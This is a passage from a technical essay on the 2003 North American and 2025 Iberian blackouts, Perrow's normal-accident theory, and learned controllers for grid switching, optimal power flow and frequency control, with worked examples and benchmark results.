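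FirstEnergy's operators could have acted during that hour. Investigators simulated cutting off 500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41, about 7 percent of the area's load and less than 1 percent of what the blackout cut off. They found that the Star-South Canton line might still have failed, because it was already touching a tree, but the next major line, Sammis-Star, would have stayed in service. Cutting off that load would have been slow, however, because FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers by remote control and would have had to send people out to switch off the rest.

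The remedy AEP did attempt could not have worked. At 15:35 it asked PJM to cancel 350 megawatts of scheduled power trades to relieve the Star-South Canton line. Such cancellations usually take effect after 30 to 60 minutes, and the line failed in less than seven. The cancellation would also have relieved the line only slightly, because most of its power was going to local customers.

### The last six minutes

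From 15:39, the lower-voltage lines in northern Ohio began to fail as well, and each failure pushed more power onto Sammis-Star, which tripped at 16:05:57. Three minutes later, several more major Ohio lines tripped within eight seconds. Between 16:10:36 and 16:10:45, lines opened across Michigan, Ohio separated from Pennsylvania, and the Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid. By 16:12, what remained had broken into islands, or disconnected pieces of grid, and many of them went dark.

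In these minutes, relays spread the outage by working as engineers had set them to. The Task Force mapped the action of zone 3 relays, which serve as backups in case the relay nearest a distant fault fails. A zone 3 relay divides the voltage by the current and trips the line if the ratio stays too low. A short circuit lowers the ratio, but so does a heavy load at low voltage. If the voltage is 10 percent below normal and the current 50 percent above it, the ratio falls to 0.9 / 1.5, or 60 percent of its usual value. The relay may then disconnect a line that has no fault when losing it would do the most harm to the grid.

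The blackout had a slow phase of an hour, when operators had time to act but did not know they needed to. The fast phase lasted six minutes, and most of it happened too quickly for operators to make a telephone call, let alone follow or stop the failures.

### Whether 2003 was a normal accident

Perrow's case for calling the 2003 blackout a normal accident rests on the fact that its failures were largely unrelated. A software error that lasted milliseconds, an operator's lunch break, a missing data link and a row of tall trees coincided one afternoon. FirstEnergy and MISO had coped with versions of several of these problems before, much as the staff at Three Mile Island had with theirs.

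The Task Force concluded that the blackout could have been prevented. It counted seven violations of reliability rules, including FirstEnergy's failure to make the grid secure again within 30 minutes of losing Harding-Chamberlin. Its simulations also show that, with Harding-Chamberlin out, the loss of Hanna-Juniper would overload another major line. A working contingency analysis would have reported this at 15:06. The electrical failures were therefore predictable, as Perrow's original placement of grids implies, and the unexpected events happened in the control rooms.

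These two readings conflict less than they seem to. The Task Force lists measures that would have stopped this blackout, while Perrow doubts that such measures would stop the next one. GE's Mike Unum told The Register that he was not sure more testing would have found the software error. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, replied that makers of critical systems ignore a large body of research on building reliable software. Unum may well be right about that error, but FirstEnergy did not need to find it. A simple program that checked every minute whether the alarms were working would have alerted the operators to the failure by 14:15, whatever its cause.

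Negligence is harder to judge. The overgrown trees look like the kind of avoidable mistake that Perrow excludes, but a study for the Task Force found that FirstEnergy's five-year tree-cutting cycle was within common industry practice, and that the practice itself was inadequate. The blackout was probably a system accident in the monitoring on top of a component failure accident on the lines. Either could have happened alone without becoming a well-known accident.

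Deregulation is a third explanation. Johnson diagrams the events and the weaknesses behind them to set out the evidence for each side, without trying to prove that deregulation was to blame. Some argue that a competitive market will not pay for reliability unless public policy requires it. Others argue that deregulation had little to do with the blackout and that political interference in the market did the harm. A group in between blames the particular way regulators opened the lines to traders. Johnson quotes a commentator who called the blackout a "Rorschach test" for people's existing worries about the industry.

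The Task Force found that trades across Ohio had minimal effect on the lines that failed in 2003, which contradicts the simplest version of the deregulation argument, that long-distance trading overloaded them. The argument that deregulation left authority over the grid divided is stronger. MISO was responsible for FirstEnergy's reliability, but FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO power over it. AEP and PJM could see an overload on the border with FirstEnergy but found no practical way to relieve it across company boundaries. The Task Force still thinks MISO should have issued orders.

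A single blackout cannot show whether large, interconnected grids are more prone to such accidents. Mazur and Metcalfe (2012) tested this with American data from 2007 to 2010 and found no link between a grid's size and its reliability, which counts against a simple reading of Perrow. Brown objects that four years is too short a period for rare events, and the arithmetic supports him. If a grid has a great blackout once every 25 years on average, the chance of seeing none in a given four years is 85 percent, and the chance of seeing none across three such grids is still 62 percent. The test is therefore useful for ordinary outages, which are frequent, but provides hardly any evidence about the kind Perrow had in mind. Size is also a poor measure of coupling, because a larger grid gives a fault more places to spread but also has more inertia.

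### Voltage in the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Digital Substation puts the loss at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the official investigation, reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity and that restoration took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators across Europe investigated the blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on their findings, describes it as the first European blackout to spread through high voltage.

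The mechanism depends on reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth between equipment and the lines without doing any work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A transmission line does both at once. Its net supply is roughly:

Q = V² × B − (P / V)² × X

Here *V* is the voltage, *P* is the power the line carries, and *B* and *X* are constants of the line. The first term hardly changes with load, but the second grows with the square of the load. In a rough example, a 400-kilovolt line 100 kilometers long has a first term of 60 megavars (the unit of reactive power) and an *X* of 30 ohms. It absorbs about 127 megavars when it carries 1,000 megawatts and supplies about 43 when it carries 300. A lightly loaded line therefore raises the voltage, and so can anything that reduces the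 power flowing on the lines.

Spain had several ways to hold the voltage down, but all of them were weak that day. Large conventional plants can adjust their reactive power as the voltage changes, but fewer of them were running to control voltage than on any earlier day of 2025, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). Several of those that were running absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Wind and solar plants operated at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. If such plants absorb 20 megavars for every 100 megawatts, cutting their output by 500 megawatts removes 100 megavars of absorption when it is needed to hold the voltage down.

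Operators could also connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but in Spain they did this by hand. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage during the morning.

Shortly after noon the grid began to oscillate. Groups of generators swung against each other, and power surged back and forth along the lines about every 1.6 seconds in the first episode and every 5 seconds in the next. Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure by reconnecting lines, reducing Spain's exports to France and putting the direct-current link between the countries on a fixed flow. The oscillations died down, but having less power on more lines raised the voltage. The operators had also disconnected some reactors, which lower voltage, when the voltage dipped during the oscillations.

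### Ninety seconds in Spain

At 12:32 the voltage was still within limits. It then began to rise at many points as large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. The main generation losses followed quickly.

| Time | Event | Power lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Small wind and solar units drop out or cut back, and local networks draw more from the main grid | About 525 |
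| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects wind and solar plants | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz trip | 727 |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open | |
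| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops | |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines also absorbed less because they were carrying less power. The voltage rose further and tripped more plants. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, put the point of no return at 12:33:18. That was 21 seconds after the Granada transformer tripped, compared with an hour for the same interval in Ohio in 2003.

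Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt grid at or below 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed up to 435 for short periods. Its rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age, which left little or no margin between the highest voltage operators could accept and the voltage at which plants were free to disconnect. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) gives the voltage on the main grid beside the Granada transformer as 417.9 kilovolts when its overvoltage protection acted, which was within even the stricter European limit. EPRI explains that quick changes on the 400-kilovolt side of such connections could produce excessive voltage on the 220-kilovolt side, where many renewable plants join the grid. The panel also found that some protection was set below the required thresholds and some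 acted without a delay to let a brief spike pass.

### What the automatic controls did

Most of the automatic controls worked as their designers intended, and several worsened the failure. The wind and solar controllers held their fixed ratio as output fell. Overvoltage relays protected individual plants by disconnecting them. The direct-current link kept exporting power until 12:33:24 because operators had fixed its flow to damp the oscillations.

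Load shedding also worked as designed but did not stop the blackout. It responds to falling frequency, and in Spain the frequency fell only after the collapse had become unavoidable. Disconnecting customers at that stage further reduces the power flowing on the lines, which can raise the voltage even more, as EPRI points out. The panel's simulations show that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe even with more inertia. Greater reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

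Some of that reserve was unused. At 12:32 Spain had connected about 58 percent of its shunt reactor capacity, and operators had no time to connect the rest. The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically. This is a difficult case for the view that automation mainly adds complexity, because the remaining reactors could have helped but operators had to connect them manually.

Perrow's theory fits the Spanish case better than the Ohio one. The Spanish blackout spread in a way nobody in Europe had seen before, and the panel found no single root cause. It stressed the interactions among plant owners, local networks and grid operators, all of whom had chosen settings for their own reasons. Rooftop solar systems that operators could not see also contributed. The procedure for calming the oscillations helped create the conditions for the voltage rise, much as safety measures contribute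 to accidents in several of Perrow's examples.

However, EPRI describes overvoltage as a persistent problem in Spain that had repeatedly disconnected plants and customers before the blackout, with episodes on April 22 and 24. Power Magazine notes that the panel found similar root causes in a 2024 incident in southeast Europe. With this many precursors, the accident is hard to call unforeseeable, even if no one had foreseen its speed. Once the cascade started, it followed a simple loop in which rising voltage disconnected plants and losing those plants raised the voltage further.

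The parties still disagree about who was at fault. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), Marina Serrano, president of the large Spanish utilities' association, blames the grid operator Red Eléctrica for running so few conventional plants and ignoring earlier alerts. EPRI's review avoids assigning blame, but two utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for it. The panel faults conventional plants, renewable plants and Spanish rules, and leaves the authorities to decide liability. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's warnings that some owners had no fault recordings to explain why their plants tripped, and that inexact clocks leave the order of some events uncertain.

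### Whether learned controllers were involved

No learned controller played a part in the 2003 blackout. Programmers had written the alarm software by hand in C and C++, the state estimator solved equations, and the relays followed settings that engineers had chosen. The panel on the 2025 blackout traces the cascade to fixed plant settings, protection relays and manual switching, and names no learned controller among the causes. However, EPRI observes that the published reports do not document which decision tools the Spanish operators had, so a learned forecasting or advisory program could have been running in the control room.

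A learned controller that relied on MISO's estimator would have started from the same wrong list of lines as the operators. If it had read FirstEnergy's measurements directly, it could have detected the open lines, because most of those measurements were correct. Whether it would then have responded correctly depends on whether its training included three line failures in a row at moderate load.

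The Spanish blackout would have been a harder test because the event was new. A simulator that models frequency in detail but treats voltage as constant cannot produce an overvoltage cascade, so a controller trained in it would have learned nothing useful for April 28. With the right training and control of the reactors, software could have acted in the minute between 12:32 and the first large trip, but so could an ordinary automatic switch that connects a reactor whenever the voltage passes a set level.

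## Learned controllers for dispatch and line switching

When a power line is close to its limit, an operator can often relieve it without cutting off customers, either by redispatch or by a topology action. In redispatch, some power plants produce less than planned and others produce more. A topology action switches a line or regroups the connections in a substation so that power flows along other paths. Researchers have trained controllers to do both. They have also trained neural networks to imitate the calculation that sets the output of every plant, and to do it much faster.

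Redispatch is expensive because plant owners want compensation, while switching costs almost nothing. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, note that the circuit breakers are already in place and can often withstand tens of thousands of operations. Even so, grid operators seldom use switching. According to *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of test problems for learned controllers, operators change the topology by hand and follow past practice because no known method can find the best arrangement of a large grid in a reasonable time.

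### How many arrangements a substation has

Many substations have two busbars, and each line, generator or group of customers connects to one of them. With everything on one busbar, the substation acts as a single junction. If an operator moves some of the connections to the other busbar, the substation becomes two separate junctions, and power flows change across the grid.

A substation with 8 connections has 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign them to two busbars. Half of these are duplicates, because swapping the two busbars changes nothing electrically, which leaves 2⁷ = 128 arrangements. Two such substations have 128 × 128 = 16,384 combined arrangements, and ten have more than 10²¹.

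Some arrangements are useless because they leave a generator or customers on a busbar without a line. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the number that remain:

2ⁿ⁻¹ − (2ᵐ − 1)

Here *n* is the number of connections and *m* is the number of those that are not lines. If the substation has five lines, one generator and two groups of customers, this removes only 7 of the 128 arrangements.

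Each extra connection at a substation doubles the number of ways to regroup it, so a few large substations account for most of the options. On researchers' test grids, the number of ways to regroup a single substation rises from about 150 on a grid of 14 substations to 66,810 on one of 36, but only to about 72,000 on one of 118. If a problem requires changes at two substations, a controller that can change only one at a time has to find the right pair in the right order, and the first change alone may make the problem worse.

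### The Learning to Run a Power Network contests

The French transmission operator RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network contests in 2019. Entrants write a program, called an agent, that operates a simulated grid in RTE's open-source software Grid2Op. The simulation advances in five-minute steps, so a four-week episode has 8,064 steps.

At each step, the agent receives the load on every line as a share of its limit, the generators' output, customers' consumption and the current arrangement of the substations. It can then regroup the connections at one substation and switch one line, or do nothing. Later contests also allow it to redispatch generators and control batteries. After changing a piece of equipment, the agent must wait before changing it again.

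The simulator computes the new flows and disconnects any line that stays overloaded for more than three steps. The episode ends early if any customer or generator loses its connection to the grid.

Designers choose the reward themselves. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, compared six versions. The simplest pays 1 for every step the grid stays in operation and 0 when it fails. The team that won in 2022 had used a more detailed reward, which for a grid without overloads is:

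r = e^(−u − 0.5n)

Here *n* is the number of lines out of service, and *u* is the amount by which the most heavily loaded line exceeds half its limit. If that line is at 90 percent of its limit and no line is out, the reward is e^(−0.4), or 0.67. With one line out, the reward falls to 0.41.

The contest grid is easier to run than a real one in some respects. The simulator handles voltage control and the balance between supply and demand, and it omits fast disturbances and the detailed behavior of relays and inverters. The basic rules also omit the N-1 rule. Since 2020 the organizers have partly compensated for that omission by adding an opponent, a program that disconnects lines without warning.

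Programs without any learning have done well. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the runner-up in 2022, from Alibaba, searched a list of 314 switching actions by brute force and used an optimizer for redispatch. The team also tried reinforcement learning but got no better results. The third-placed team, from the Honda Research Institute, generated 1,000 random line-switching actions, combined them with redispatch, and at each step chose the one that most reduced the highest line load.

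Most learned entries also rely on hand-written rules. They take no action until a line reaches a set load, often about 95 percent of its limit, and they reconnect lines as soon as this is allowed. Many also return the grid to its normal arrangement when the danger has passed.

### Agents tested in 2026

Zetto and colleagues tested an agent modeled on AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. When a line passes 98 percent of its limit, the agent runs up to 250 simulations of what might follow from different actions. At each branch it tries the action *a* with the highest value of:

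Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

*Q* is the average reward that the action has earned so far in state *s*, and *P* is a neural network's estimate of how promising the action is. *N*(s) counts visits to the state, *N*(s, a) counts trials of the action, and *c* sets how much the agent explores. An untried action gets ten times the exploration bonus of an equally promising action tried nine times. The network then learns to imitate the choices that kept the grid running longest.

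On a grid of 14 substations, this agent survived an average of 98.4 percent of a four-week episode with the simple survival reward, and 92.8 percent with the 2022 winner's reward. An agent that did nothing survived 10.5 percent. An agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, survived 40 percent, and a version of it with hand-written rules and other refinements survived 92 percent.

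Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough and that a reliable controller needs such rules. They suspect that the search and the rules matter more than the learned part. One of their comparisons supports this, since the search did almost as well without the network's guidance (7,220 steps) as with it (7,250). The scores are somewhat inflated because they average each run's best result during training.

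In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) replace most of the simulations with a neural network that predicts how heavily loaded the worst line will be after each possible action. The agent keeps the 64 or 512 actions with the lowest predicted loads, depending on the grid. A second network scores these actions for their longer-term results, and the agent combines those scores with the predicted loads to choose an action.

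Dogoulis and Cordy tested the agent on five weeks not used in training. On 14 substations, it matched an exhaustive search that simulated every action one step ahead, and both kept the grid running through all five weeks. On 36 substations, it earned 94.6 percent of the search's reward and was about 200 times faster. But the search took only 184 milliseconds per step on average, or about six minutes of computing for a simulated week, so speed is a weak reason to replace it on a grid of that size.

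The 118-substation test was much harder, with an opponent that could disconnect up to three lines at a time. The agent kept the grid running for an average of 36 hours out of 168, compared with 9 hours for plain PPO. A switching-only version of the program that won in 2023 lasted 60 hours. Its designers had tailored it to this grid, and it could make several changes per step, while the new agent could make only one.

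*MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) divided the grid among several agents, much as real grids have several control areas. On a grid with 14 substations, the agents had to coordinate their switching. Depending on the setup, each agent saw the state of the whole grid or only its own part. The best method kept the grid running 79 percent of the time over two years of test data, compared with 38 percent for a single agent controlling the whole grid. On a grid with 118 substations, the same method failed at switching. Actions that relieved lines in one area often overloaded distant lines, and the agents had trouble connecting a failure with the earlier action that had caused it.

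Redispatch was easier to learn. On a grid with 118 substations, the single agent kept the grid running 67 percent of the time and the group of agents 58 percent, compared with 34 percent for a simple rule that reconnected lines.

Marchesini and colleagues also trained agents under explicit safety limits on the 14-substation grid. With a ban on cutting off customers or splitting the grid, the agents' survival fell to 19 percent, about the same as doing nothing. With a cap on overloads, it fell to 4 percent. Adding safety limits to training is evidently not enough to produce a safe controller.

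| Test | Doing nothing | Simple rule or search | Plain PPO | Main agent or agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zetto and colleagues, switching, 14 substations | 10.5% | Not tested | 40% | 98% |
| Marchesini and colleagues, switching, 14 substations | 18% | Not tested | 38% | 79% |
| Marchesini and colleagues, redispatch, 118 substations | 29% | 34% | 67% | 58% |
| Dogoulis and Cordy, switching, 14 substations | Not tested | 100% | 83% | 100% |
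| Dogoulis and Cordy, switching, 118 substations | Not tested | Not tested | 6% | 22% |

The percentages show the average share of an episode that the grid survived. They are comparable only within a row, since the episodes differ in length and difficulty. A one-step search scored perfectly on the smallest grid, which has 14 substations, and this suggests that the grid is a poor test of whether learning is necessary.

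### When the forecast is wrong

The test weeks in these studies were new to the agents but came from the same kinds of simulated weather and demand as the training weeks. In an earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues adapted their winning agent from 2022 to plan the next day's switching and redispatch. In the contest setting, the agent and its redispatch optimizer together had survived 82 percent of the time, against 75 percent for redispatch alone, and had cut redispatch costs by 60 percent.

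As a planner, the agent worked best when it could use both redispatch and switching. On simulated days with overloads, redispatch alone left 0.68 percent of the original overload, and switching alone left 5.2 percent. Giving the two methods equal preference left 0.39 percent and needed a fifth as much redispatch as using redispatch alone.

The researchers then changed the wind output after the agent had planned its switching. They raised or lowered it by 10 percent everywhere, or raised it by 25 percent in one half of the grid and lowered it by 25 percent in the other. More than three quarters of the switching actions still reduced the overload, but a few did far worse than doing nothing, with what the researchers call "potentially disastrous overflows". An average over all the actions would hide these cases, which matter most for the risk of a blackout.

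### A switching action that fails at the next outage

A switching action can also be right for present conditions but leave the grid unable to withstand the next failure. Suppose wind farms in the north supply 100 megawatts to a city and 600 megawatts to a region in the south. Lines A and B run from the north to the city's substation, line C runs from the substation to the south, and line D runs directly from north to south. All four lines have the same impedance, the alternating-current counterpart of resistance.

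Line C carries 220 megawatts, 10 more than its limit. An agent splits the city's substation, putting line A and the city on one busbar and lines B and C on the other. Power can now reach line C only through line B, so more of it flows through line D, and the load on line C drops to 200 megawatts.

| Line | Limit (MW) | Before the split | After the split | B fails without the split | B fails after the split |
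|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 160 | 100 | 267 | 100 |
| B | 300 | 160 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 210 | 220 | 200 | 167 | 0 |
| D | 450 | 380 | 400 | 433 | 600 |

Without the split, the grid would survive the loss of line B with every line inside its limit. After the split, losing line B puts all 600 megawatts on line D, a third more than it can carry, and if its relay disconnects it the south goes dark. Losing line A instead would black out the city. Before the split, either A or B could have failed without harm. (Neither arrangement would survive the loss of line D.)

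Redispatch would have avoided this. Moving 40 megawatts of production from north to south reduces the flow on line C to 204 megawatts, and the grid can still withstand the loss of line A or B. But if southern power costs 50 euros more per megawatt-hour, redispatch costs 2,000 euros an hour, while the split is free.

An agent whose reward counts only survival and cost will therefore tend to choose the split, and training may not correct this. If lines A and B each fail once a year on average, the chance that one of them fails during a four-hour split is about 1 in 1,100, so the agent would receive the full reward in nearly every training episode.

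The contests' opponent makes such failures much more common in training. Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023), in *Managing power grids through topology actions*, also tested candidate actions by simulating each one with the loss of each line on a chosen list. They used the results to extend an earlier agent's list of actions from 208 to 508. With this and some other improvements, the agent's contest score rose from 46.89 to 49.12. The gain was small, but requiring actions to work after a line loss is much more realistic.

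Testing every action against every line failure on the 36-substation grid, which has 59 lines, takes almost four million simulations. A fast learned controller would be more useful here than in the one-step search, because it could pick a few dozen candidates for a conventional contingency analysis to check. Switching can also help meet the N-1 rule. Han and colleagues describe its use after an outage to secure the grid against the next one.

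### Learned approximations of optimal power flow

Optimal power flow is the calculation that finds the cheapest plant outputs the grid can safely carry. In outline, it is:

minimize Σ cᵢ(Pᵢ)

Here cᵢ(Pᵢ) is the cost of producing Pᵢ megawatts at plant i. The solution must satisfy the alternating-current flow equations at every bus and stay within the limits on each plant's active and reactive power, each bus's voltage and each line's load.

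These equations make the problem hard to solve quickly on a large grid. Real-time markets therefore use a simplified version, DC optimal power flow, which ignores reactive power and treats every voltage as normal. Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026), in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, note that solutions to the simplified version never satisfy the full equations. A fast approximation of the full problem could therefore improve on present practice even with some errors.

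*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) compared two designs on grids of 57 to 793 buses. Each network learned from 40,000 examples of demand and the corresponding solutions. One design predicts the plants' settings, and a conventional program then solves the flow equations for the voltages and line loads. This was 40 to 140 times faster than the full optimization. The other design predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple algebra gives everything else. It was 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than the full optimization.

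The faster design predicts voltages that imply demand at each bus that differs slightly from the actual demand, so supply and demand do not quite match. The slower design matches them exactly, but its flows may still exceed a limit. Average violations were small in both designs.

Giraud and colleagues also calculated guaranteed upper bounds on the violations, because averages over test cases don't show how bad the worst case could be. Their method starts with the full range of possible demand and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values the neural network could produce. The bounds were larger than any violation in the test cases. Penalizing the worst case during training reduced the bounds, and for the slower design the bound on generator voltage violations fell to 0.1 of normal voltage or less.

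On a 400-kilovolt grid, 0.1 of normal voltage is 40 kilovolts, while Spain's voltage rules in 2025 left a margin of at most 5 kilovolts. The true worst case may be well below the bound, but such a loose guarantee would have been of little use in Spain. The guarantee also assumes a fixed set of lines, so it no longer applies once a line trips.

Chen and colleagues worked on a much larger grid, with 9,241 buses and 1,445 generators. Their neural network starts from the simplified DC solution and learns only how to correct it. During training, an optimizer finds a solution near the network's output that meets every limit, and the network learns to reduce the distance between the two.

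The same optimizer can repair the neural network's answers in use. The repaired answers satisfy every limit, but the whole procedure is only 1.6 times faster than solving the original problem. Solving only the flow equations instead makes it 40 times faster, but some generators then exceed their reactive power limits. The average violation across all quantities was about 0.0002 in the paper's units, but the largest violation in each solution averaged 0.66, or 66 megavars. A real generator cannot supply or absorb that extra reactive power, so the voltage near it would differ from the calculated one.

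In Chen and colleagues' tests, the network's violations were about as large with lines missing as on the intact grid. However, they left out 11 to 13 percent of the line failures they had sampled on this grid, because the DC calculation had no solution or the flow equations were close to unsolvable. An operator would probably most want to know about those failures.

### How close these controllers are to live use

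All of these experiments took place in simulation, including the demonstration of the 2023 prototype by Fuxjäger and colleagues, which comes closest to control-room use. The prototype also works as an adviser. When it predicts an overload, it suggests a ranked list of actions within three seconds, with checks on whether the grid would survive another failure, and a person decides what to do.

Marchesini and colleagues, who include RTE staff, write that their agents are "not directly deployable". They propose further simulation, then running the software alongside operators without giving it control, and safety filters that block dangerous commands. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools for grid operations. Swissgrid already activates balancing energy automatically, but that is a simpler task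 than choosing a grid's topology.

### Effects on Perrow's features

Topology agents loosen coupling in one respect, because switching gives operators an alternative to redispatch when a line is overloaded. Perrow counts having only one method as a feature of tight coupling. The benefit lasts only if operators keep the freed capacity in reserve. If they use it to send more power over the same lines, the grid loses that slack and also depends on the agent.

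A hand-written rule that keeps an agent idle until a line reaches 95 percent of its limit also leaves people little time to question the agent's choice. Planning the switches a day ahead, as Fuxjäger and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem.

The effect on complexity depends largely on how many unfamiliar arrangements an agent uses. Operators know the normal arrangement of their grid, but an agent that picks from 66,810 alternatives could give them one that nobody has run before. That would add to what Perrow calls "limited understanding". The overloads on distant lines in the 118-substation tests are the kind of unplanned interaction he had in mind. But van der Sar and colleagues describe an agent from 2021 that ran a 14-substation grid through 96.5 percent of its test weeks by regrouping only three substations. Operators could study the arrangements of so few substations in advance.

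Agents can also add common-mode connections. Both top entries in 2023 built on the agent Lehna and colleagues had developed, so a flaw in its design could have affected both. A safety check that uses the same simulator and list of lines as the agent isn't independent of it either. If the list were wrong, like the one at the Midwest coordinator MISO in 2003, the agent could choose a dangerous switching action and the check could approve it.

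Learned optimal power flow could make the grid easier to understand, because it accounts for voltages and reactive power that the DC version ignores. But it also removes the warning that the operator gets when a conventional optimizer cannot find a solution within the limits. A neural network produces plausible numbers for any demand, even one the grid cannot meet, so the operator needs a separate calculation to detect the problem.

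## Learned controllers for frequency, balancing and voltage

A program that orders balancing energy or adjusts voltages can take several minutes, but a controller that steadies the frequency after a power plant fails has to act within about a second. Researchers have built learned controllers for all three tasks. The frequency controllers have the strongest mathematical guarantees, but the tests described below took place in simulators and, in one case, partly in a laboratory. Swissgrid's balancing autopilot has no such guarantee, but it has activated reserves on the Swiss grid since May 2025. In China, State Grid had installed a learned voltage controller in a control center in Jiangsu province by 2020.

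### How a stability guarantee works

Inverters that help steady the frequency usually follow a rule called droop, in which the change in power is proportional to the deviation in frequency. They could follow almost any other curve. A learned curve might, for example, ignore small deviations to spare a battery and respond strongly to large ones.

A learned response can make the grid's frequency swing instead of settling. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020) trained two kinds of neural network on a model of the New England grid with 10 generators and 39 buses. One kind was free to learn any response. Its training score levelled off at a reasonable value, but in a test the generators' frequencies oscillated violently. It had trained on a limited number of two-second cases, and its good results on those did not carry over to the test.

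For the other kind, they restricted the shape of the response in advance, using a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The method looks for a quantity *V* that is zero when the grid is at rest and positive otherwise, much like the energy of a swinging pendulum. If *V* always falls, the grid has to come to rest. Cui and colleagues proved that this happens if the controller at each bus meets a simple condition:

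u(0) = 0, and u(a) ≥ u(b) whenever a > b

Here u(ω) is the power a device takes from the grid when the frequency is ω above normal, and a negative u(ω) means the device adds power. The device does nothing at normal frequency, and its response never weakens as the deviation grows.

A grid with a single bus shows why this works. Its frequency follows the equation:

M × dω/dt = p − Dω − u(ω)

*M* stands for inertia, *p* is the surplus of power, and *D* measures how strongly customers' equipment and conventional generators respond by themselves. The frequency can settle at a value ω* where the right-hand side is zero. If *V* is ½M(ω − ω*)², then:

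dV/dt = −D(ω − ω*)² − (ω − ω*) × (u(ω) − u(ω*))

The first term can only reduce *V*. The second cannot increase it either, because a response that never weakens gives both brackets the same sign, so their product cannot be negative.

Suppose the grid has a surplus of 40 megawatts and *D* is 100 megawatts per hertz. At 0.1 hertz above normal, customers and generators absorb 10 megawatts and a battery absorbs 30, so the frequency can settle there. But suppose the learned curve dips, so that the battery absorbs only 5 megawatts at 0.2 hertz above normal. If a disturbance pushes the frequency that far, the grid absorbs only 25 megawatts and the frequency keeps rising. If the battery still absorbed 30 megawatts, the total would be 50 and the frequency would fall back.

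The proof for a whole grid adds the power that flows between buses to *V*. To ensure that the controller always meets the condition, Cui and colleagues built each curve from straight segments that could not slope downward. Training could change only the slopes and the bend points. The restricted controllers were stable in simulation. Their average penalty, which combined the largest frequency deviation with the use of the devices, was about 11 percent lower than that of the best straight-line rule.

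### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that voltages stay at their normal values, lines lose no energy, and reactive power can be ignored. It would therefore have offered no protection against the Iberian blackout, which spread through high voltage. The proof also assumes that the grid has a steady state to return to and that neighboring buses are less than 90 degrees out of phase, so it does not apply to a grid that is already breaking apart.

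The proof also assumes that the controller responds instantly to the true frequency, which real inverters cannot quite do. The controllers remained stable when Cui and colleagues added the measuring device and more detailed generator models to their simulations, but the proof does not cover these details. It also does not cover a battery that runs out of charge during a disturbance and stops following its curve.

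However, the proof doesn't require the controller to have data on the grid's inertia or on which lines are in service. Each controller reads only the frequency at its own bus, so a wrong list of lines, like the one that disabled the Midwest coordinator's state estimator in 2003, would not affect it.

The stability guarantee doesn't limit how far the frequency falls, so a stable grid can still be in serious trouble. Suppose the single-bus grid loses 130 megawatts of generation and its battery can supply at most 30. Customers and generators make up the other 100 megawatts, and the frequency settles one hertz below normal. The controller meets Lyapunov's condition throughout, but on an American grid relays would have started to cut off customers when the frequency was half a hertz below normal.

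### Frequency controllers tested in 2025 and 2026

Later designs try to keep the frequency within a set limit as well as stable. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used wind turbines to support a small grid with two diesel generators. An optimizer first computed the best response to each of many disturbances, given its size. A neural network then learned to reproduce these responses from local measurements, without the size of the disturbance as an input.

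The stability condition requires V = xᵀPx to fall at every time step, where *x* lists the deviations in generator speed, engine power, valve position and turbine speed, and *P* is a matrix of weights. Training alternates between making the network copy the optimizer more closely and adjusting the network and *P* until they meet the condition. The stability proof applies to a simplified linear model of the grid, so Kamal and colleagues also ran a detailed simulation. In the simulation, a sudden shortfall of 0.75 megawatts lowered the small grid's frequency to about 59.35 hertz without the controller and about 59.5 hertz with it.

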